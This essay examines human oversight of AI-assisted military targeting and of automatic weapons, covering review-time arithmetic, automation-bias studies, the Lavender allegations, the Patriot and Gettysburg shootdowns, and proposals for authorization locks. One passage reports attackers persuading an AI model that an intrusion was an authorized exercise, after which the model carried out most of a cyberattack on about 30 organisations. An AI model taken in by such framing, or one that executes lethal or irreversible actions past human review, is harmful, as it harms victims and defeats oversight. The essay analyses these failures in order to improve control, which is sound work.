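An obvious objection to any scheme that fixes intent beforehand is that the situation will change and the machine will keep serving the original purpose. On the fourth night at the port, families fleeing the fighting along the coast may arrive in small, unlit boats that look empty on radar. Nobody mentioned them in the order. A patrol-boat captain would understand at once that the commander would want them to come in safely, but the defensive system would only compare the boats with its list of object types.

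Military history supports the objection. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan with fixed phases nearly led the British to disaster. Directives for machines are more detailed than that plan, so they could go out of date faster.

Purposes usually last longer than plans, and Annett and Giordano rely on this when they put intent at the slow end of their spectrum. The commander will probably still want the port open on the tenth night, even if the enemy has changed its boats, routes and timing. But the machine works from a zone, a list of object types and some thresholds, and those can become wrong while the purpose stays the same.

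A better reply is to write the directive so that people keep checking whether its assumptions still hold. Under Devitt's scheme, the system would compare what it senses with the conditions assumed in the directive and identify any difference. The commander could require it to stop and ask when the difference is large, for example when it detects three times the usual number of small boats. If permission expires every morning, somebody has to review the settings. Pfaff's feedback also helps if the staff checks each day whether grain is still arriving, as well as how many attack boats the system stopped.

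These measures work well at the port, where the commander is nearby and can change a setting within minutes, but badly for a machine on a month-long patrol out of contact, because the commander can't update it if a ceasefire begins. The only protection then is to allow the machine less from the start, by giving it a shorter permission that covers fewer types of object and ruling out force wherever a change of policy could make an attack disastrous.

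Having an officer approve each action at the last moment doesn't avoid the problem either, because the officer may also be acting on an outdated purpose, particularly if nobody has told them about the families in the boats. The commander should tell the operators which changes would void the directive, and give the most junior person on watch the authority to suspend it.

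## Approving what an AI system recommends

Suppose a captain on night duty must approve any strike on a vehicle that an AI system has found. The approval is a real decision only if the captain could just as easily have refused. The captain therefore needs evidence besides the system's own output, time to examine it, and an understanding of the strike's purpose. A refusal also has to stop the strike, and nobody should fire if the captain doesn't answer.

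American commanders promise that people will keep making the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post, he praised AI tools for doing work in seconds that used to take hours or even days, but the officers who make the final decisions have not sped up as much.

### How fast the recommendations come

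The comparison of 20 Maven users with the 2,000 people who staffed targeting in Iraq in 2003 comes from a study by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Sensors and networks also improved after 2003, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the 2,000 noticed other people's mistakes.

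General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said that Central Command had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", as Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. That is, on average, about one target every 86 seconds.

Kurilla was describing the capacity of a system he had helped to build. The White House's count for the Iran campaign averages about 340 targets a day, although RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* mentions claims of more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Staff had probably studied many of the opening targets long before the war, so those targets may have been checked more thoroughly than the pace of the strikes suggests. Staff cannot study a launcher in advance if it first appears during the fighting. Neither the staffing claim nor Kurilla's includes an error rate.

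Producing target lists faster can also weaken a practical limit on how much a force destroys, even if the lists contain no errors. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and slow staff work used to keep most armies well below what the law allowed. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives the example of a human process that finds a hundred targets in a year and a machine that finds fifty in a day. An officer may check and correctly approve each of the fifty without anyone asking whether the force should destroy that much.

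Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest tightening the proportionality rule for AI-assisted strikes. One version would presume a strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeded a fixed level. Shereshevsky concedes that such a rule might encourage the defending side to move in among civilians. He also presents his argument as theoretical, since nobody knows whether armies full of hatred would destroy much less without the software.

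### Four reviewers and a thousand recommendations

Suppose four officers each spend all of an eight-hour shift reviewing recommendations. Together they have 4 × 8 × 60 = 1,920 minutes. If the software sends them 300 recommendations, they can spend 6.4 minutes on each. If it sends 1,000, they can spend 1.92 minutes on each.

An officer with six minutes to review a recommendation might watch the drone footage, compare it with another source and ask an analyst a question. With less than two minutes, the officer could probably do only one of these. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, and hurrying reduces the share of errors that officers catch from 80% to 50%, the number of errors they miss rises from 2 to 5 in every 100 recommendations.

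| | 300 items, 80% caught | 1,000 items, 80% caught | 1,000 items, 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per item | 6.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 24 | 80 | 50 |
| Errors approved | 6 | 20 | 50 |

The number of approved errors is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of recommendations, e the share that are wrong and c the share of those errors that officers catch. The list grew by a factor of 3.3, but approved errors grew more than eightfold. Of the 44 extra errors, 14 come from the longer list and 30 from the hastier checking. The middle column shows the result a headquarters would expect if it assumed that its officers check as well in two minutes as in six.

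The 80% and 50% are invented, so a real headquarters would have to measure its own figures. It could do so in an exercise by slipping known errors into the list and counting how many the reviewers stop.

Restoring 6.4 minutes per item at the higher volume would take 14 reviewers instead of four. The four officers could instead spend less time on easy items. If they clear 800 easy items at a minute each, they have 5.6 minutes for each of the other 200. This works if somebody can tell which items are easy. If the software sorts them by its own confidence scores, the mistakes with the highest scores will get only a minute of review.

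### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

The arithmetic assumes that hurried reviewers let errors through, but automation bias would lead unhurried reviewers to do so too. Psychologists also describe the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgment.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively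 tested or still in training. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they have learned where it fails. People who got every practice round wrong also switched on AI advice more often, over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got them all right.

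About half the advice was correct, so switching was not in itself a mistake. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates for rounds in which the AI was wrong are about 8% and 18%.

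That is encouraging, although the study can't show whether training made the difference. The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than bias, which is harder to accept. The percentages are supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but they are based on 516 rounds. That is nearly all of the rounds in which AI advice should have come up, about 524 of the 1,180 easier rounds. The 516 therefore appear to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. Cadets who kept their answer in those rounds would be counted as averse, even though they had no reason to switch.

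The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as "high confidence", meaning extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the description had no bearing on whether the advice in this experiment was right, though in a real headquarters it would be sensible to give more weight to a tested system. An officer who knows only that a system has passed its tests could make the same mistake by trusting it on a road unlike those in the tests.

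In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied conditions closer to those of real targeting decisions. They built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if expected collateral damage was high. The gap closed when the researchers supplied more detail about the information behind the recommendation. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

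Reviewers who approve less often don't necessarily have better judgment, because an approval rate doesn't show whether they refuse the right recommendations. An officer who decided by tossing a coin would stop about 50 of the 100 errors in the thousand-item list, but would also reject about 450 good recommendations. The effect of the extra detail is uncertain for the same reason. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, credits the detail with making people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, but it might just have reassured them.

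A smaller Australian experiment did score answers as right or wrong. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers watch short films as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. In the scenario, the trainees were covering a patrol and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The person approaching had a rifle in some films and a camera or phone in others. Some films had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

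The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned them that labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest effect. In one set of films, the trainees did much worse when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle, so they had more trouble holding fire correctly than firing correctly.

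The evidence from senior officers covers their opinions rather than their conduct. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. The officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. These preferences are reasonable, but an officer who holds them could still approve a bad target when tired.

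### From a survey to a command post

None of these experiments supports the common assumption that soldiers will accept whatever a machine recommends, but they are weaker evidence about how soldiers would respond to recommendations after three weeks of war.

In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong about half the time. Real targeting software would be withdrawn if it erred that often, and its greater accuracy makes it harder to supervise. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has found no errors in the last 40 recommendations has learned that checking is a waste of time. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for participants to learn this.

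The aircraft task also measured only whether people followed bad advice. It did not test whether they failed to act because the software raised no alarm. On the road, that might mean ignoring a gun that the program had missed. Nor did it test what War on the Rocks (2026) calls the triage trap, in which the software filters the options before a commander sees them. Annett and Giordano describe a similar problem.

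Pressure from the army can also lead officers to approve a system's recommendations. According to the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, commanders who trust their own judgment and turn out wrong may look reckless, while those who follow the software can argue that they used the best tool available. Survey participants did not face this risk to their careers. Kahn and colleagues note that officers may approve bad targets without any bias of their own if headquarters orders them to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. They blame the senior leaders who wrote the procedure.

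Too little trust in a system can be as deadly as too much. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that investigators found the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that the operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kahn and colleagues go further and say that the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. Training officers only to doubt the system would not have prevented the shootdown.

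### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations of nominal approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of an AI system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Responsible Statecraft, Lavender gave every Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. Soldiers then entered the results into a program called "Where's Daddy", which alerted them when a suspect had returned home. +972 had earlier described the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, which proposed targeting buildings that militants were using.

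The reports alleged that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war, that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong, and that officers approved targets after as little as 20 seconds. If the first two figures were right, some 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The four reviewers in the example above could get through all 37,000 in less than seven shifts at 20 seconds each, but would need about four months at 6.4 minutes each.

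The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The military said its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and called +972's figures "baseless in fact". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, sets out both sides in an article on approving AI-recommended strikes.

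Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, gives an account that supports the denial, but it concerns the Gospel, which proposed places. The allegation about 20 seconds concerned Lavender's list of people. Mimran told SIGNAL Media that the Gospel was a decision-support tool and that commanders could disregard its recommendations. He had taken part in deliberations in which a team of experts weighed the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the law, a process nobody could complete in 20 seconds.

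Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they attribute the outcome to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. That would shift the blame to the commanders, but it wouldn't make the strikes any safer. A commander who lowers the score at which a person becomes a target adds names to the list and makes each one less certain, and the officers who approve those names may be following the rules exactly.

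Software may also have influenced the estimate of civilian harm. The NZ Herald carried what appears to be the same investigation, which describes software that used drone footage and phone connections to mobile masts to estimate how many civilians were in an area. If an officer relied on one program for the target and another for the number of civilians, reading the screen carefully would not have independently checked either. The order of 7 October 2023 had raised the number of civilians whom officers could endanger, so a rough estimate was more likely to fall within the limit.

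How long officers took, whether that time was typical, how many people were on the list, and how the errors were measured all remain in dispute. The two accounts also overlap more than they seem to. A database that only cross-references sources becomes a list of people to kill if officers approve nearly everyone on it. An officer could have spent the 20 seconds on a final sign-off after hours of analysis, or on the only check a person made.

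Records of when each name appeared, what the officer opened and when the officer approved the name would settle most of this. The Cove's article notes that, even by the military's own account, the process is not documented well enough to withstand independent review.

In the Israeli experiment, personnel from the same armed forces were wary of software, which makes it less likely that Israeli officers are naturally credulous about machines. But they were answering a survey they knew researchers would read, with no queue of targets and no commander asking for more, so their answers do not show how officers behave in operations. If officers did approve names in 20 seconds, their orders and workload are the more likely explanation.

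### Five draft procedures from the Australian Army

The Cove's article describes a hypothetical Australian commander in a coalition headquarters at 2.47 am. A partner country's model recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's analysts have spent 16 hours studying the target's movements, but the commander has never met any of them. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. With no procedure to follow, the commander makes up questions, gets answers and approves the strike. It goes well, but the commander keeps thinking about it for six months.

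The article offers five draft procedures for units to adapt so that the next commander will not have to improvise. It gives no times and reports no trials, so the times below are rough guesses.

| Procedure | Time before the strike | How it can become ritual |
|---|---|---|
| Read out confidence and source | 10 to 20 seconds | People recite numbers without weighing them |
| Flag suspect data | A few seconds, if someone set the flag earlier | Every target carries a flag |
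| Ask a second approver | 30 seconds to several minutes | The second officer trusts the first |
| Run a legal script | 1 to 2 minutes | The lawyer gives five quick yeses |
| Trigger a later review | None, but perhaps 30 minutes afterwards | Staff fill in forms that nobody reads |

Even at their shortest, the four steps before the strike take more than 100 seconds in total. A unit that ran them one after another would overrun the 90-second window, so it would have to do some of the work beforehand or in parallel.

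The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any warning about the data, and the commander repeats each element before approving. This would reveal if the commander wrongly believed that the target came from a human analyst or that an older model was still running. At 15 seconds each, a thousand readings would take 250 minutes, or 13% of the four reviewers' time.

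A model's confidence score can mislead a commander. A score of 0.94 sounds like a 94% chance that the target is lawful, but it may not mean that, especially on a road full of refugees. A commander who hears high scores all night will also soon stop paying attention to them. It would help if the operator also had to give one reason for doubt, because the reason would change from target to target and be harder to ignore.

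Kreps would go further and standardise what officers do with the scores. For instance, officers could be allowed to act immediately when confidence is high, required to review the recommendation when it is medium, and required to seek more information when it is low. This would stop two allied units from treating the same score differently. But it would also remove the human check when the model is confident and wrong, so it is better suited to setting the order in which officers review targets than to deciding whether they review them.

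Staff flag a target if the origin of the training data is unknown, if a partner supplied the recommendation, or if engineers have recently updated the model. The strike can still go ahead, but the flag changes the paperwork and makes a later review more likely. Flagging adds little burden at the moment of decision because somebody can do it hours earlier.

In a coalition, though, nearly everything comes from a partner. The target at 2.47 would have carried a flag, and the other six on that night's list probably would have too. Because officers ignore a warning that is always on, a unit could reserve the flag for the few conditions that have caused errors before and require one extra check whenever it appears.

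Under a second-approver rule, another officer must also approve any strike that passes some threshold, such as a given level of expected civilian harm. The unit decides who that officer is and how long the strike may wait. If the second officer also catches half the errors, independently of the first, the 50 bad approvals in the example fall to 25.

A second officer will prevent far fewer mistaken approvals if they look at the same screen and already know that a colleague has said yes. An easy remedy is to have the second officer answer before hearing the first officer's decision. Software that misses civilians can also keep a strike's estimated harm below the threshold for a second review, so a random sample of low-estimate strikes should go to the second officer as well.

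The legal officer works through a script of five questions: whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether the strike is proportionate, where the data came from, whether Australia's own rules of engagement allow the strike, and what the officer would ask with ten more seconds. The lawyer in the article has 30 seconds, which leaves six seconds for each question.

A commander with time for only one of the five questions should ask the one about independent evidence, because if the answer is no, the other four don't matter. The questions about the partner's data and Australia's rules can mostly be settled before the shift, which leaves more time for the target itself. A lawyer can answer the proportionality question by rote, reading the estimate off the screen and saying yes, but the question about ten more seconds is harder to answer that way. If the lawyer has a good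 answer to it, the commander should ask whether the strike can wait.

**Triggering a later review.** After an AI-recommended strike, the unit records the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any data flag. A higher headquarters then looks for patterns across many strikes. This takes up none of the 90 seconds, but reviewing a thousand strikes at half an hour each would take more than 60 people a full working day. A unit carrying out that many strikes a day would have to review a sample.

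The draft covers strikes but not rejected recommendations. If officers reject good recommendations, nobody will find out, and a unit that studies only its strikes could mistake excessive caution for accuracy. Including some rejected recommendations in the sample would fix this.

### When the time runs out

All five procedures treat the 90-second limit as fixed, but a commander should ask where it came from. The limit may be real, because a missile crew is about to fire or a vehicle is about to disappear into a town. Sometimes the only pressure is the next target in the queue, in which case the headquarters has set the limit and can change it. Even if the limit is real, the commander should hold fire when nobody can verify the target in time.

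A commander can use the rejection rate as a rough check on whether approval has become automatic. In the thousand-item example, even hurried reviewers should reject about 50 recommendations. If they reject two, either the software is far more accurate than expected or they have stopped checking. The commander should look at which recommendations officers reject rather than set a target, which would only encourage them to reject items at random. Kreps proposes giving several units identical inputs in exercises and comparing what they do, which would show whether one headquarters approves targets that another rejects.

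The article in The Cove ends with a reminder that officers can say no. Refusing is easier when their commander has said in advance that an honest refusal will not be held against anyone, even if the target turns out to be genuine.

The commander can also limit how many recommendations the software sends. If a proper check takes 6.4 minutes, four reviewers can handle 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and any others have to wait. Some targets will escape as a result, and some of those may later kill the commander's own soldiers. The commander might pull reviewers off everything else to check a launcher preparing to fire on the town, while a warehouse can usually wait until morning.

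## Supervising systems that act without further approval

At the port, attack boats could arrive faster than an officer can review them, so the commander has let the defensive system stop uncrewed boats without further approval. An officer watches the screen and can press a stop button. For most boats, though, the last person to decide on the use of force will be whoever chose that operating mode, perhaps hours earlier.

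Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it holds fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Some drones may now have a similar switch. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) repeats an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight around mid-2024. The evidence from air defence is much better, because armed forces have used automatic modes there for decades and have published inquiries into some of the disasters.

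### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, traces the trouble to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly jets, airliners and missiles share the sky. The mode's rules could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases there, and when Patriot entered service in 1984 the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

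That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came out of the war confident. Hawley warned colleagues in 1992 to be cautious with the mode, but his warning had no effect.

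Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew saw the symbol for one heading straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

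The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. But the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the aircraft around them. They also lacked the codes for a simpler form of identification friend or foe (IFF) that all coalition aircraft used. They were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal.

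The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

It is unclear how much the mode mattered that night. According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes both of the war's Patriot shootdowns to the habit of relying on automatic operation. If a person authorised the shot, that approval was a weak check, because the crew saw a missile symbol and had almost nothing to compare it with.

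Commanders then wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot.

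The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the missile defence a substantial success and noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. The two mistakes made up 18% of engagements because, as on the refugee road, real targets were so rare. Measured against sorties, they come to about one in 20,500, which would be a very low error rate in a test report.

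The Board found that Patriot's operating procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control. Training also needed to change. Tests before the war had shown that the software misclassified some tracks, but training never covered this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing according to which officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the air. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation.

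Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017 it had not lengthened their training much.

### The Vincennes and correct data

Giving people more control doesn't guarantee better decisions. In 1988, the captain of the USS *Vincennes* personally decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655, although the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied largely accurate data.

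The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes a crew already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that fighters also used. One sailor announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter, perhaps after picking up a signal from a military aircraft still on the ground. Another kept reporting that it was descending towards the ship, although his console showed a steady climb. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his own console.

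The captain was watching the gunboats on a large shared screen, which could not show altitude. He had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but waited until it was about nine miles away. By then he had less than a minute left, and while he waited, he had received false reports that the aircraft was diving.

Senior officers disagreed about how much those reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought they might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was heading for the ship and not answering. Crowe also wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. The system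 correctly measured the airliner's height and course, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was.

The Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their computer, and the *Vincennes* crew misread correct information from theirs. An operator could guard against both errors by checking one basic fact against a second source before firing, but only if that fact is easy to find on the screen. Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

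### The Gettysburg in December 2024

On 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, after mistaking them for Houthi cruise missiles. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. Another missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

Automation mattered in this case, although the ship apparently did not fire by itself. The captain decided to engage, and the investigation called that decision imprudent and preventable. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention automation and attributes the incident to poor joint training, the crew's failure to challenge one another and a lack of cohesion in the strike group.

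That summary leaves out the failures in the systems that produced the picture on the captain's screen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that IFF and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, failed repeatedly. The sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working. The Navy found related software faults in Aegis across its ships and has spent more than $55 million on fixes.

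Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the system listed the two jets as "unknown". So automation contributed by giving people a poor picture of the situation without making its flaws obvious. But Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators thought people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

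### When the stop comes too late

The *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the battle watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, by which time it could not have helped either crew.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in June 2026, uses "review latency" for the delay that arises when a system acts faster than a human can review its actions. If an autonomous system finishes an action before anyone can intervene, nobody really supervised that action, and the commander answers for the result without having made the decision.

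An officer can prevent a mistaken attack only if they can stop the system before it fires. Suppose the port system takes four seconds from selecting a boat to firing. The officer needs three seconds to notice the alert, 15 to compare the radar with a camera and two to press stop, or 20 seconds in all, which is too slow to save the boat. If the system selects a new boat every ten seconds, it will have fired on two before the stop takes effect. The stop button is still worth having because it can end a run of mistakes, but it can't prevent the first one.

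A commander should therefore ask for measurements of how long the machine takes to do something irreversible and how long a tired operator takes to stop it. If the operator is slower, human judgment has to come earlier, in the choice of mode, area and target types.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) credits Directive 3000.09 with ensuring that autonomous weapons "allow for termination". A weapon could meet that standard and still act before anyone had time to terminate it. Annett and Giordano (2025) set a better test in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. They want warnings to reach a person early enough to respond "before consequence", and they want supervisors in the field to be able to override the system at once. They accept that this will cause some delay.

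Even a long response window helps only if the operator is paying attention. The Army general who asked for a study of the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley reads the research as showing that people are very bad at this kind of watching and slow to retake control when something goes wrong. Rotating operators and running drills should help, but probably not enough to make a 20-second response reliable at four in the morning.

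### Oktenli's three proposals

Oktenli wants engineers to build the commander's authority into the system so that it cannot act without that authority. The article reports no trial of this idea, but the air defence cases allow a rough test.

Oktenli would have a separate mechanism, preferably with its own hardware, decide whether an action is authorised. An enemy may be able to persuade an AI model to abandon its own restraint, but persuasion doesn't work on a mechanism that allows an action only with a valid permission. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, the attackers convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it carried out most of an intrusion against about 30 organisations.

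There is a strong case for an outside lock on systems built on language models. A lock is more useful there than on older systems such as Patriot and Aegis, because trained models are less predictable. The older systems run on fixed rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why they failed, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out.

But a lock can only check the information it receives. The Tornado met every criterion for a lawful shot in self-defence, so a separate mechanism using the same classification would have approved the shot. Keeping the launchers on standby before the F/A-18 shootdown was already a lock of this kind. It prevented firing until an officer made a launcher ready without realising that this would fire a missile. A better lock would have warned the officer and requested confirmation.

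Oktenli also proposes that the system wait for a fixed period before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. The Tornado case supports this well, since a short wait would probably have corrected the classification. A pause after the *Gettysburg*'s first missile might have prevented the other crew's near miss if someone had been listening to the radio. The captain of the *Vincennes*, however, did pause, and the extra time made his information worse. A pause is useful when new evidence is likely to arrive and someone is assigned to review it.

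The remaining proposal is to give the system less freedom when the stakes are higher. A drone might move or collect more sensor data by itself but need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian buildings. It would also hand the decision to a person whenever its inputs became less trustworthy. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot supports this proposal. Its automatic mode was nearly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

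The difficulty is that a person or machine has to recognise the stakes. The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as a missile, which would have nobody aboard, so the stakes of destroying it looked low. A rule about untrustworthy inputs would not have helped the *Gettysburg* unless the ship detected its own IFF failure. Engineers could design the system to leave any mode that relies on IFF automatically when IFF is lost.

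Oktenli also warns that many harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, as when the port's software gradually shifts its defences north. Grading each action by its target does not solve this, so the supervisor needs a limit on the total change the system can make before someone reviews it.

### When holding fire costs lives

A system that does nothing by default protects people from its mistakes, but it can leave others exposed to enemy attack. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or loss of life. Some might have got through if the system had waited for slow human approval. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks automatic operation is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, because operators who insist on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed.

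The *Vincennes* crew also had reason to fear waiting. In 1987 Iraqi missiles had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. Under rules of engagement revised after the attack, captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews.

Whether a system should fire or hold fire by default depends on how many deaths each mistake would cause. Let p be the chance that a contact is a hostile missile, M the deaths if a real missile gets through, and F the deaths if the defender shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft by mistake. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths than holding fire when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). If a missile would kill 50 people and the aircraft might be a jet with a crew of two, the threshold is about 4%. If the aircraft might be an airliner carrying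 290 people, the threshold is about 85%.

This calculation explains why one default can't suit both a missile attack over empty sea and a busy air route. It also weakens Oktenli's proposal as a general rule, since in air defence both action and inaction can be irreversible. It is not a rule for when to fire, because the legal duties to civilians apply whatever the result.

A more workable version would limit automatic fire to the few threats that leave no time for review and require approval for everything else. Patriot could have stayed automatic against well-confirmed ballistic missiles while a person approved any shot at something that might be an aircraft. That rule would not have saved the F/A-18, because the system had displayed it as a ballistic missile. The system would also have needed a second sensor to confirm the track.

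### Narrowing or withdrawing permission

The table lists signs that a commander should narrow or withdraw permission for automatic action. Most come from the shootdowns, and most were visible before anyone fired.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Identification equipment or data links fail | *Gettysburg* | Require approval for each shot until someone confirms the repair |
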